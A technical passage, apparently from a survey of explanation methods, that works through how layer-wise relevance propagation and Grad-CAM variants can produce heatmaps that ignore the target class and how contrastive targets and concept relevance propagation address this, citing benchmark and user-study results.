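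On ResNet-50, the composites did not solve the problem even at the level of regions. The network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid. After a few 3 × 3 convolutions, each position depends on most of the grid, so relevance mixes across the whole image. Results from VGG-16 therefore don't show that a composite will work on another architecture.

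Tuning a rule to reduce noise can bring class-insensitivity back. Binder and colleagues derive limits on the total relevance that LRP-αβ can produce. If the pass starts with a total of 1 and crosses $t$ layers, then with α = 1 + β

$$\text{positive relevance}\le 2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t,\qquad \text{negative relevance}\ge-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}.$$

For β = 0, the second limit is zero, so there is no negative relevance. For β = 1, the limit on the positive relevance quadruples with every layer. These limits are worst cases, but Gibaru and Nyiri found that on ConvNeXt-Tiny, α = 2 and β = 1 still made the absolute relevances add up to 21 times the logit in the median photograph.

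In Binder and colleagues' faithfulness tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the maps became worse when β was too high or γ too low. For SwinV2-Tiny, a vision transformer, they give γ = 10 as an example of too low a value and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. At γ = 1,000, the unit with contributions of 6 and −2 passes on 2.0007 and −0.0007, which is practically what the positive-only rule gives. This setting would do better in a faithfulness test for a single class, but such a test would not show whether another class gets the same map.

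### The random-logit test

The simplest check is to use the same rule to compute maps for the predicted class and a randomly chosen class, then measure how similar they are. The check needs more than one image because the result depends on the pair of classes. Photographs with two objects, such as a zebra and an elephant, make the test more informative, since a class-sensitive method should move the relevance from one object to the other when the target class changes.

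The similarity measure also affects how alike the maps appear. Under the positive-only rule, a random class with a negative logit gives a map with reversed colours, which a signed measure may count as very different even if the pattern is the same. Gu and colleagues avoided this by drawing their random classes from the top 100, which ensured positive scores. Ignoring the signs, however, can hide a real difference. In a network with two classes, the maps of the two probabilities are negatives of each other, so their absolute values are identical even though the signs separate the classes perfectly. It is therefore safer to compare the signed maps first, then again with one inverted.

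Two classes may get similar maps because they share most of their evidence, so high similarity doesn't prove that the propagation rule caused it. A Persian cat and a Siamese cat, for example, both have whiskers and pointed ears. Even with the contrastive method of Gu and colleagues, similar classes got similar maps. Shared evidence may also explain part of the basic rule's correlation of 0.76, since the two most probable classes for a photograph are often related.

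Maps can also look alike because of the part of the logits that all classes share. In the running example, the maps for A and B have a cosine similarity of −0.63. Adding 50 to feature 2's contribution to every class leaves all predictions the same, but the maps become (4, 49, 1) and (−2, 53, 1), with a similarity of 0.99. The basic rule loses no information here, because each map correctly describes its logit.

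One can test whether the rule is responsible by comparing the relevances of the two classes both in the last hidden layer and at the pixels. If they are already alike in the hidden layer, the classes share evidence or have a large common part. If they differ there but the pixel maps are nearly identical, the layers below have removed the difference. The test with random relevance vectors is a second check that doesn't depend on the choice of classes.

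The random-logit test can expose a method that ignores the class, but low similarity between the maps of different classes doesn't prove that a method is good. A program that filled each map with random numbers would pass easily, and noise probably accounts for some of the difference between the basic rule's maps. A method that passes still needs a separate test of whether its maps describe the network correctly.

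## Explaining one class against the others

Adding up the maps of all classes leaves only the common part. Subtracting class B's map from class A's cancels that part and keeps the meaning of the signs clear. Red marks features that favour A over B, and blue marks the reverse.

More generally, one can multiply each logit by a weight $q_k$ and explain the sum. The sum is a contrastive target if the weights add up to zero:

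$$T(x)=\sum_k q_k f_k(x),\qquad \sum_k q_k=0$$

For any method whose maps add up, the map of $T$ is the weighted sum of the class maps. Splitting each class map into the common part and its remainder gives

$$\sum_k q_k\bigl(\bar R_p+D_p(x|k)\bigr)=\bar R_p\sum_k q_k+\sum_k q_k D_p(x|k)=\sum_k q_k D_p(x|k).$$

Adding the same function to every logit changes no prediction, and it doesn't change a map that explains one class against the others. The weights add up to 1 in a single-class map and to the number of classes in an all-class map, so both of those maps include the added function.

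### Three ways to choose the rivals

Let $t$ be the target class. The simplest contrastive targets compare its logit with the mean of all $n$ logits, with the logit of one rival $s$, or with an average of all rivals that gives probable classes more weight. The weights in that average are

$$\alpha_s=\frac{e^{f_s}}{\sum_{k\ne t}e^{f_k}},$$

and they keep the values they have for the original image. In the running example, B gets a weight of 0.993 and C gets 0.007.

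| Target | Formula | Map for A | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Logit minus mean logit | $f_t-\frac1n\sum_k f_k$ | (4, −1, 0) | 3 |
| Logit minus one rival's logit (B) | $f_t-f_s$ | (6, −4, 0) | 2 |
| Logit minus weighted rivals | $f_t-\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s f_s$ | (6.0, −3.97, 0) | 2.03 |

Feature 3 gets zero in all three maps, which is correct because removing it changes no probability. The map for A minus B also predicts the effect of removing the other features. Removing feature 1 lowers A's lead over B by 6, from 2 to −4, while removing feature 2 instead raises it by 4.

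However, the signs depend on which class A is compared with. If C replaces B, the map for A is (6, 1, 0), and feature 2 changes from blue to red. This feature lowers A's logit by 1 but C's by 2, so it is evidence for A over C, though it is still evidence for B over A. Both maps are correct, but a reader can interpret each one only if its caption names both classes being compared.

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang call the three approaches mean, max and weighted contrast. Their mean leaves out the class being explained, which multiplies the map by $n/(n-1)$, but this makes no difference once software has scaled the colours. Max contrast uses only the rival with the highest logit, so the two most probable classes get the same map with the colours swapped, and all other classes are ignored. In one of their bird photographs, the head supports both the most probable class, "groove-billed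 ani", and the third most probable, "shiny cowbird". Weighted contrast shows that the head supports the cowbird more. Max contrast doesn't show this because it leaves the cowbird out of the comparison.

Mean contrast has the opposite weakness. In a classifier for 200 bird species, it gives each rival a weight of only 1/199, and Wang and Wang found that its maps looked almost the same as ordinary ones. Two similar species share a lot of evidence that the other 198 lack, and subtracting the mean leaves most of it in both maps.

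### Logits or probabilities

Weighted contrast is closely related to the gradient of a probability. If the logit of class $t$ rises slightly, its probability changes at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$. If a rival's logit rises, $p_t$ changes at the rate $-p_t p_s$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla f_t-\sum_{s\ne t}p_t\,p_s\,\nabla f_s .$$

The probabilities of the rivals add up to $1-p_t$, so $\alpha_s=p_s/(1-p_t)$. Taking $p_t(1-p_t)$ out of both terms gives

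$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\nabla f_t-\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s\nabla f_s\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the gradient of the third target. In the example, $p_t(1-p_t)$ is 0.106, so gradient times input for A's probability is 0.106 times (6.0, −3.97, 0), or about (0.63, −0.42, 0). A single gradient pass starting at the probability gives weighted contrast without a separate pass for every class. Wang and Wang prove the same for Grad-CAM, provided its final ReLU is removed.

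The equivalence holds only for methods that use the gradient at the image itself. Shapley values for A's probability are 0.76 and −0.22 for the first two features. Their ratio differs from that of 6.0 and −3.97 because Shapley values also average over inputs with features missing. Integrated gradients also differs, because it includes gradients near a baseline of zero, where all three classes are about equally probable. B and C therefore each get a weight of about one half there, and feature 2 has a value of about −1.5 relative to 6 for feature 1.

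As with two classes, the map fades when the network is confident, because of the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$. Rescaling the colours makes it visible again, but rounding can distort it. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 is stored as exactly 1. The computed derivative for the target's logit is then zero, while the tiny derivatives for the other classes remain, so the rescaled map would show only the other classes, with reversed signs.

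The log-odds avoid both problems:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=f_t-\log\sum_{s\ne t}e^{f_s}$$

Their gradient is the bracket above without the factor in front. Like the probability, they depend only on differences between logits, but they keep growing as the network becomes more certain.

Many published heatmaps don't make clear whether they explain a logit or a probability. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so libraries such as Captum often explain logits. This happens even with integrated gradients, which its inventors proposed for probabilities. Wang and Wang recommend always stating which of the two is explained. In their experiments, logit maps located the object better, while probability maps better showed what separates the classes. They also show that, with two classes, training a softmax classifier makes the difference between its two weight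 vectors equivalent to the single weight vector of a yes-or-no classifier. The difference between the logits therefore corresponds naturally to the single score for which Bach and colleagues first defined the signs of relevance.

### Contrastive starting values in LRP

The LRP backward pass for a contrastive target starts with $q_k f_k$ at each class. For A minus B, the initial relevance is (4, −2, 0), and the basic rule gives the correct map, (6, −4, 0).

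The contrastive version of LRP that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2018 starts differently. The target class gets its own logit, and an equal negative amount is divided evenly among the other classes:

$$r_t=f_t,\qquad r_s=-\frac{f_t}{n-1}\quad\text{for } s\ne t$$

These relevance values add up to zero, but the corresponding weights on the logits may not. Relevance $r_k$ at a class corresponds to a weight of $r_k/f_k$. For A, the method starts with (4, −2, −2), which corresponds to weights of 1, −1 and 0.67, and these add up to 0.67. Under the basic rule, the map is (4.67, −5.33, 0.67), so feature 3 is red although it has no influence on the choice.

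Gu and colleagues used the positive-only rule in most layers. In this example, that rule would give (3.2, −1.5, −1.7), so the irrelevant feature 3 would appear to be the strongest evidence against A. Their method then sets all negative values to zero, leaving (3.2, 0, 0). In this case, that step removes the false evidence from feature 3, but it also removes the real evidence against A.

The second variant uses only the target class. It runs one pass with the target's last-layer weights and another with those weights multiplied by −1, then subtracts the second map from the first. Under the basic rule, the result would always be zero, because reversing the sign of every contribution also reverses the sign of their sum, so each share stays the same. Under the positive-only rule, the second pass assigns relevance to the features that lower the score. For A, the two passes give (3.2, 0, 0.8) and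 (0, 4, 0), and the difference is (3.2, −4, 0.8). The −4 is evidence against A that the positive-only rule normally leaves out, but this variant also ends by setting negative values to zero, so the final map is (3.2, 0, 0.8). Feature 3 stays red because the variant cannot remove evidence that A shares with other classes.

In their patch-covering test on VGG16, the two variants lowered the correct class's score by 0.38 and 0.39, barely more than ordinary LRP's 0.37. The gain was larger on AlexNet, where the variants lowered it by about 0.21 and 0.20, compared with 0.16 for ordinary LRP. On both networks, the variants also located the labelled object much more accurately than ordinary LRP did, which suggests that the subtraction removes relevance from the background and from other objects.

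Subtraction cannot restore differences between classes that the lower layers have lost. If a conserving rule made all maps multiples of one pattern, a pass whose starting values sum to zero would give a blank map. In practice some difference usually remains, and scaling the colours makes it visible however small.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, criticise giving every rival class the same penalty. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the elephant class gets no larger penalty than hundreds of classes that aren't in the picture. Their method starts instead with the derivatives of the target's probability, $p_t(1-p_t)$ for the target and $-p_t p_s$ for each rival, and also discards negative values at the end.

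This gives plausible rivals more influence, but it doesn't reproduce weighted contrast, because the method uses the derivatives, which are weights, as relevance. Under the basic rule, the map for A would be about (0.21, −0.18, −0.03), with feature 3 slightly blue. Multiplying each derivative by its class's logit before the backward pass would correct this and give (0.63, −0.42, 0). Wang and Wang also object that using the softmax gradient as initial relevance isn't sufficiently justified.

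Iwana and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. They covered the most relevant point of each map with a patch between 1 and 9 pixels wide and measured the target's probability. When the target was the correct class, covering the point chosen by their method lowered the probability more than covering the points chosen by the other LRP versions. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better than their method for patches of 5 pixels or more.

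The researchers then repeated the test with the second most probable class as the target, so finding the main object was no longer enough. Their method now did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM now did worse than contrastive LRP. Covering the point that ordinary LRP rated most relevant raised the probability of the second class, presumably because that point lay on the main object. The researchers' method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a small part of it, such as some chocolate sauce.

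### Subtracting maps or merging outputs

To compare classes A and B with LRP, one can either subtract B's map from A's or merge the two outputs into a single unit with weights $w_A-w_B$ and explain its output, $f_A-f_B$. The contributions to the merged unit are 6, −4 and 0. Whether the two methods give the same map depends on the rule used in the last layer.

| Rule in the last layer | A's map minus B's map | Map of the merged unit |
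|---|---:|---:|
| Basic | (6, −4, 0) | (6, −4, 0) |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | (4.22, −2.44, 0.22) | (3, −1, 0) |
| Positive-only | (3.2, −1.5, 0.3) | (2, 0, 0) |

Under the positive-only rule, A has a logit of 4 and positive contributions that add up to 5, so each positive contribution shrinks to 80 per cent. B has a logit of 2 and positive contributions that add up to 4, so each shrinks to half. Feature 3 contributes 1 to both classes, but it gets 0.8 in A's map and 0.5 in B's, so subtracting the maps leaves 0.3. In the merged unit, feature 3 has a weight of zero and cancels before the rule is applied. But the rule then deletes feature 2, the only evidence for B.

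The merged unit can also give a feature the wrong sign when the target class scores lower than the class it is compared with. For B against A, the output is −2 and the only positive contribution is the 4 from feature 2. The positive-only rule would give this feature a relevance of −2, so the heatmap would show it in blue even though it favours B.

Using the basic rule in the last layer avoids all of this. The layers below then start from the same relevance either way. Their shares don't depend on the relevance, so the result is the same whether the subtraction comes before or after them.

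### Contrastive versions of Grad-CAM

*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) replaces the logit in Grad-CAM with the target class's logit minus either the mean of the other classes' logits, their maximum, or the logarithm of the average of $e^{f_s}$ over those classes. The third version has the same gradient as the log-odds, so before the final ReLU it equals weighted contrast.

Piland and colleagues compared the mean, maximum and logarithmic versions with ordinary Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, after scaling every map to run from 0 to 1. For the mean version, the mean squared difference from Grad-CAM was below 0.001 on every network. It was between 0.03 and 0.09 for the maximum version and between 0.006 and 0.085 for the logarithmic version. They see the mean version's close match as an advantage, because it can replace Grad-CAM on ordinary networks without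 changing the results. But because the maps are so similar, the mean version will also give two classes nearly the same map when Grad-CAM does.

The mean version offers protection against tampering. A term added to every logit, like the one in Lerma and Lucas's altered VGG19, cancels. Piland and colleagues tested a broader attack, in which they trained each network for one more epoch so that its heatmaps would highlight the edges of the image. On ResNet-50, the attack changed Grad-CAM maps by a mean squared difference of 0.23 and the mean version's maps by 0.06. The mean version's maps also changed less on two other networks, but not on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the difference was 0.11 for Grad-CAM and 0.12 for the mean version.

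Such resistance can also arise without contrast. Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher derivatives but explains a single logit, changed by 0.03 on DenseNet, compared with 0.05 for the mean version. The experiment also did not test an attacker who knows about the contrastive target and trains the network against it.

CASE takes the rivals from the network's own mistakes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, use validation images to find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. They average the gradients of those classes' logits with respect to the last convolutional layer and remove from the target's gradient $\gamma_t$ the part that points along this average $\bar\gamma$:

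$$\gamma_t^{\perp}=\gamma_t-\frac{\langle\gamma_t,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The method multiplies the result by the activations and uses a ReLU to remove the negative values. This projection resembles a subtraction when the gradients of the confused classes are similar, which is the case it is meant for, but its weights don't have to add up to zero. In the running example, the gradients of A and B point in roughly opposite directions, so the fraction is −0.71 and the formula adds some of B's map to A's. The resulting map for A is (2.57, 1.14, 1.71), where feature 2, the main evidence for B, is red.

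To test class-sensitivity, Williamson and colleagues compared the most relevant 5 per cent of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent. Across four convolutional networks and two image collections, most of the five existing methods failed, even for classes with unrelated meanings. CASE had consistently lower overlap, and covering the most relevant pixels in its maps lowered the network's confidence about as much as it did for the other methods. The projection could remove nearly the whole gradient and leave no usable map, but this happened in none of the 4,774 maps the researchers checked.

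### Groups and pairs of classes

Comparing a class with all its rivals at once can mix classes that compete for the same object with classes that refer to a different one. For example, ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a cello and a guitar "cello", "acoustic guitar", "banjo", "violin" and "electric guitar". "Violin" competes with "cello" for the same object, while "banjo" refers to the guitar. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues therefore group the classes first. They list the most probable classes for each training image and group classes that often appear in the same list. Some groups contain lookalikes, such as hare and wood rabbit, and others contain things that often share a photograph, such as a computer mouse and a keyboard.

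A group $G$ has the logit $\log\sum_{c\in G}e^{f_c}$. The first stage subtracts the map of all other groups from the map of one group, which shows where the group's object is. The second stage compares each class with the rest of its group, only within that region. In the example, the bottom of the instrument's body supports "cello" over "violin", and the middle of the strings supports "violin" over "cello". A ReLU after each subtraction sets negative values to zero. Xie and colleagues trace the idea of subtracting maps to the 2017 paper on DeepLIFT and a 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

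The maps were evaluated on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting the most relevant pixels first and tracking the target's probability multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. A faster fall in this product gives a lower score, which is better. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the score was 0.0075 for separate class maps, 0.0072 for a single subtraction and 0.0058 for two stages.

They also asked 120 students to match two heatmaps with two class names. Half had experience with image networks.

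| Heatmaps shown | Experienced students | Beginners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate class maps | 45% | 40% |
| One-stage contrast | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% |

With separate maps, the students did no better than guessing. The improvement from one stage to two cannot be credited to the grouping alone, because the one-stage method in this study multiplied one map by the inverse of the other, which did worse than subtraction in the deletion tests.

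Every contrastive map leaves out evidence that the compared classes share. In the running example, feature 3 raises every logit, but a map of A minus B makes it look unused. Fur and ears in a photograph may be why a network gives only dog breeds high scores, yet they can be blank in a map that compares two breeds.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, solve this by showing both halves of the subtraction. They use integrated gradients to explain the difference between two logits, but assign the values to ten visual concepts extracted from a hidden layer instead of to pixels. Each value is the sum of the concept's effect on the target's logit and its effect on the rival's logit with the sign reversed. For A minus B, the two parts would be (4, −1, 1) and (2, −3, −1). Feature 3 still totals zero, but its separate values of 1 and −1 show that it supports both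 classes equally.

ResNet-50 often confuses "beagle" and "English foxhound". When these classes were compared, several important concepts strongly affected both logits, and these effects partly cancelled. More concepts clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared with "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with it less. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the logits more than removing two random ones. Visser and colleagues trust the ranking and the signs more than the exact values because the ten concepts only approximate the hidden layer.

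The methods differ in whether a reader can see evidence for the rival:

| Work | What the backward pass starts from | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Target's logit and equal negative amounts for the rivals, or negated weights in a second pass | Removed |
| Iwana and colleagues | Derivatives of the target's probability | Removed |
| Wang and Wang | Target's probability | Kept |
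| Xie and colleagues | Class or group and its rivals in separate passes | Removed |
| Piland and colleagues | Target's logit minus a summary of the rivals' logits | Removed |
| Williamson and colleagues | Logits of the target and of often-confused classes in separate passes | Removed |
| Visser and colleagues | Difference between two logits | Kept |

If a method removes negative values, the map for A minus B becomes (6, 0, 0), and feature 2 looks as irrelevant as feature 3. Computing a second map for B minus A recovers feature 2's contribution, giving (0, 4, 0).

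### Testing the signs

Wang and Wang tested whether the signs of Grad-CAM maps predict how a network chooses between its two most probable classes. They used images from five collections of similar-looking things (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars) and included only those whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each map, they blurred either the negative or the positive regions and measured the target's share of the two classes' combined probability. Blurring the negative regions should raise that share, and blurring the positive regions should lower it.

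Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on the birds with their own code. They blurred equal areas for both kinds of map, so that neither had an advantage. Both studies used VGG-16:

| Target and regions kept | Share before | Single-class map, original | Weighted contrast, original | Single-class map, repeat | Weighted contrast, repeat |
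|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First class, positive | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| First class, negative | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Second class, positive | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Second class, negative | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the original study, the signs of the second class's own map were useless for this purpose, because the class's share rose to about 0.4 whether the network received the regions marked for the class or those marked against it. Single-class maps did better on the other collections. For aircraft, the share was 0.62 with the regions marked for the class and 0.35 with those marked against it, but weighted contrast separated the two more clearly, at 0.83 and 0.15.

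Another experiment changed every pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of a gradient. Following the gradient of a logit mainly raised the logit, while following weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. The replicators confirmed this on nine networks, after they corrected an equation in the original paper and learned from Wang and Wang that the pixel changes had been three times as large as reported.

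Eriksson and colleagues consider these results unsurprising. The tests measure probabilities, so a map computed from the probability should score best. The results show that the signs of weighted contrast fit the choice between classes, but they don't show that its maps are better for other purposes.

The researchers couldn't reproduce some of the original findings. Their heatmaps had much larger negative areas, and they couldn't explain the difference because Wang and Wang hadn't described how they drew theirs. With FullGrad, a method that also includes the effect of biases, every contrastive map was entirely negative until the researchers shifted its zero point, so the signs before the shift could not separate evidence for and against a class. On a vision transformer, most Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image, with or without contrast. A method that traces the transformer's attention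 through its layers worked better and could separate the rice from the noodles on a plate.

Contrast also added little when one class dominated. For bird images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave the first class a share of 0.98 with either kind of map. Keeping the negative regions gave it 0.44 with single-class maps and 0.35 with weighted contrast. When no other class is close, the weighted average covers many unlikely classes whose maps largely cancel, so the result is close to the single-class map. If the confident prediction is wrong, comparing it directly with the correct class is more useful, because the user chooses the second class and its low probability doesn't matter.

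### Tokens as classes

A language model that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time is also a classifier. Its classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, and the softmax turns their logits into probabilities for the next token. Everything about common parts and contrastive targets therefore applies, but the heatmap colours the words of the preceding text.

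The large vocabulary makes the choice of rival more important. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model predicts "France". If the rival is "Germany", "Paris" should be the main evidence, because "capital of" supports both countries. If the rival is "the", "capital of" should matter more, because a place name is expected after it. Subtracting the mean logit compares "France" with the whole vocabulary, most of which doesn't fit the sentence, so the map mixes evidence that the next word is a country with evidence that it is France.

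Questions with a fixed set of answers are easier to explain. If a model must answer "yes" or "no", the difference between the two logits is a natural target. Vocabularies often contain several versions of each answer, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The group logit that Xie and colleagues use for images can combine these versions, so that the map reflects the answer rather than its spelling. For text classifiers with ordinary labels, Visser and colleagues describe an earlier method by Jacovi and colleagues that keeps only the part of a hidden representation that separates the prediction from an alternative label, then measures how changing highlighted words or annotated concepts affects that part.

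A longer answer consists of many predictions, each with its own alternatives. Summing one contrastive target per position still gives meaningful signs, because at every position the weights sum to zero and the target is the token the model wrote. A red word is evidence for the written text over the chosen alternatives in total, although it may be evidence against some of the individual tokens. Summing all the logits at each position would produce the all-class map again.

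## Hidden concepts, image regions and several true labels

Even a map for a single class adds together the relevance of all the hidden units at each pixel. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, used a network that classifies birds and computed a separate map for each species. Almost all of the maps highlight the head or upper body, but they don't show whether the network used the shape of the beak, the colour of the eye or something else.

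The heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head. It doesn't show whether the network used their colour, their shape or both, nor how much they contributed compared with the feathers. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) addresses this by splitting a class map into the contributions of individual hidden units.

### Masking hidden units

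CRP extends the masking used at the output layer to the hidden layers. Each channel in a convolutional layer holds the responses of one learned filter. Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept, such as fur, and mask whole channels. In a fully connected layer, they treat each unit as a concept.

The user chooses a set of conditions $\theta$, which lists the outputs and hidden units that may pass on relevance. If $\theta_l$ contains the units selected in layer $l$, the message from unit $j$ in that layer to input $i$ is

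$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x|\theta\cup\theta_l)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\sum_{c\in\theta_l}\delta_{jc}\cdot R_j(x|\theta).$$

The fraction is the usual share. The sum is 1 if unit $j$ is among the selected units and 0 if it isn't. $R_j(x|\theta)$ is the relevance that reached unit $j$ under the conditions in the layers above. In a layer without conditions, all units pass on their relevance as usual.

To compute a map for "dog and fur", CRP starts with the logit of "dog" and sets all other outputs to zero. It propagates this relevance down to the layer that contains the fur channel, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. Conditions in different layers combine like a logical "and", so the map contains only relevance that started at "dog" and passed through "fur".

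Conditions within one layer work like "or". If the user selects the channels for fur and eyes, relevance can pass through either, and the result is the sum of the fur map and the eye map.

To measure how much a concept contributed to the class score, one adds up the relevance in its map:

$$R^l(x|\theta)=\sum_i R_i^l(x|\theta)$$

In a photograph of a dog, the fur has more total relevance than the eye. The eye is brighter in the ordinary class heatmap for "dog" because its relevance is concentrated in a few pixels, while the fur's is spread over much of the image. Similarly, the dotted texture of the plumage is the most relevant concept for the Northern Flicker, although the head stands out in the class heatmap.

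A channel's total is of little use unless the reader knows what the channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues therefore show each map next to example images in which the same channel was highly relevant. For the flicker, the examples show dots for two channels, red spots for a third and black eyes for a fourth. The researchers chose these names by looking at the examples and acknowledge that they are subjective.

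### Why the unit maps add up to the class map

Once the class $y$ is fixed, each unit $j$ in a hidden layer has a relevance $R_j(x|y)$. The shares in the layers below depend only on the forward pass, so the relevance of pixel $p$ is

$$R_p(x|y)=\sum_j t_{pj}\,R_j(x|y).$$

Here $t_{pj}$ is the share of unit $j$'s relevance that reaches pixel $p$. The CRP map of unit $j$ is one term of this sum, so the maps of all the units in the layer add up exactly to the class map.

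Suppose the three features of the running example are hidden units above two pixels. Pixel 1 receives 75 per cent of unit 1's relevance, half of unit 2's and none of unit 3's, and pixel 2 receives the rest. Each entry in the table gives the relevance of pixel 1 and pixel 2:

| Selected unit | Class A | Class B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unit 1 | (3, 1) | (−1.5, −0.5) |
| Unit 2 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
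| Unit 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| All units | (2.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |

Both pixels are red in A's class map, so the map doesn't show that unit 2 lowers A's logit. In B's class map, pixel 1 is blank because its negative relevance through unit 1 cancels its positive relevance through unit 2. Values can also cancel in an all-class map, but here both are contributions to B's logit, so the zero means that pixel 1 makes no net contribution to that logit.

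The maps add up to the class map only if all the relevance passes through the chosen layer. In residual networks, shortcut connections let some of it bypass a layer. Achtibat and colleagues found that in ResNet34, one convolutional layer received about 52 per cent of the relevance on average and another only about 0.6 per cent. Adding maps from consecutive layers counts the same relevance more than once.

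### The signs of hidden units

Because the class stays fixed, the signs of the unit maps keep their meaning. Achtibat and colleagues use them to compare four channels in a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons or keys. For one image of a remote control and one of a laptop, the four activation maps were partly similar, so someone looking only at activation might think the channels are redundant.

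In the relevance maps for the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost exactly reversed. The fourth channel, which responds to both round and angular buttons, had little or no relevance for either class but is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". If the backward pass had started at "remote control" and "laptop" together, much of the relevance in the first three channels could have cancelled out.

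Unit maps can also explain a blue area in a class map. In one example, a network that classifies faces as male or female correctly labelled a photograph as "female", but the class map was blue around the person's yellow collar. The class map alone doesn't show whether the network was responding to the colour or to the collar itself. The CRP maps and example images pointed to two channels that respond to shirt collars, which suggests that the network had learned to associate this kind of clothing with men.

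### Selecting a hidden unit without a class

CRP can also start at a hidden unit instead of an output. The unit's activation is then the initial relevance, and the map's colours show how each pixel contributed to that activation rather than to any class. If unit 2 in the example has an activation of 1, its map is (0.5, 0.5). Both pixels are red because they activate the unit, although the unit is evidence for B and against A.

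Starting the pass at all the outputs and masking only the hidden layer produces a different map. Unit 2 then receives −1 from A, 3 from B and −2 from C, which add up to zero, so its map is blank. The caption "unit 2" alone could describe either map.

The class also matters when choosing example images. The usual method picks the images that activate a channel most strongly. For one VGG-16 channel, these images show thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. Achtibat and colleagues instead picked the images in which the channel was most relevant to the class, and most of these showed written characters. The characters were watermarks on photographs from several ImageNet classes, including "safe", "whistle" and "can opener".

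The same channel also helps the network recognise pumas by their whiskers, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes instead of removing the channel.

### Do concept explanations help people?

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people can use CRP to tell if a network relies on an irrelevant feature. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs. For one network, they added a thick black border to the training images of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border became a useful clue. For the other, they added it to all the training images, so it carried no information about the class. Removing the border from the test images lowered the target's logit by an average of 31.2 per cent in the first network and 0.3 per cent in the second.

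The researchers recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each participant saw 14 images with explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
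|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

With CRP, participants detected the border's influence in 89.1 per cent of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 per cent of the others. The figures were 74.9 and 52.6 per cent for Grad-CAM, and 53.7 and 49.7 per cent for integrated gradients. The integrated gradients group was the most confident, although its accuracy was close to chance.

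The study tests concept explanations, not the choice of class, because no group saw a map for all classes at once. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the unit maps. The CRP group saw the four most relevant concepts with heatmaps, example images and short text labels, so the examples or labels may account for part of the advantage. A program generated the labels, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Participants also knew in advance which feature to look for, which made the task easier than discovering an unknown shortcut.

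### Outputs with many positions

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it has a score for each class at each position. An object detector proposes many boxes, each with its own class scores. To compute a heatmap for these networks, the user must choose a region or a box as well as a class.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, extended CRP to both tasks. To explain class $y$ in a segmentation, they start with

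$$R_{(p,q,c)}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } c=y \text{ and } y \text{ has the highest score at } (p,q),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the coordinates of an output position. The backward pass therefore starts from every position that the network assigns to class $y$. The user can restrict it to a smaller region, such as the wheels of a bus, by setting the other positions to zero.

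For class $y$ in box $k$ of an object detector, the initial relevance is

$$R_{(b,c)}=\delta_{bk}\,\delta_{cy}\,f_c(x),$$

where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$ in that box. All other boxes and classes start with zero.

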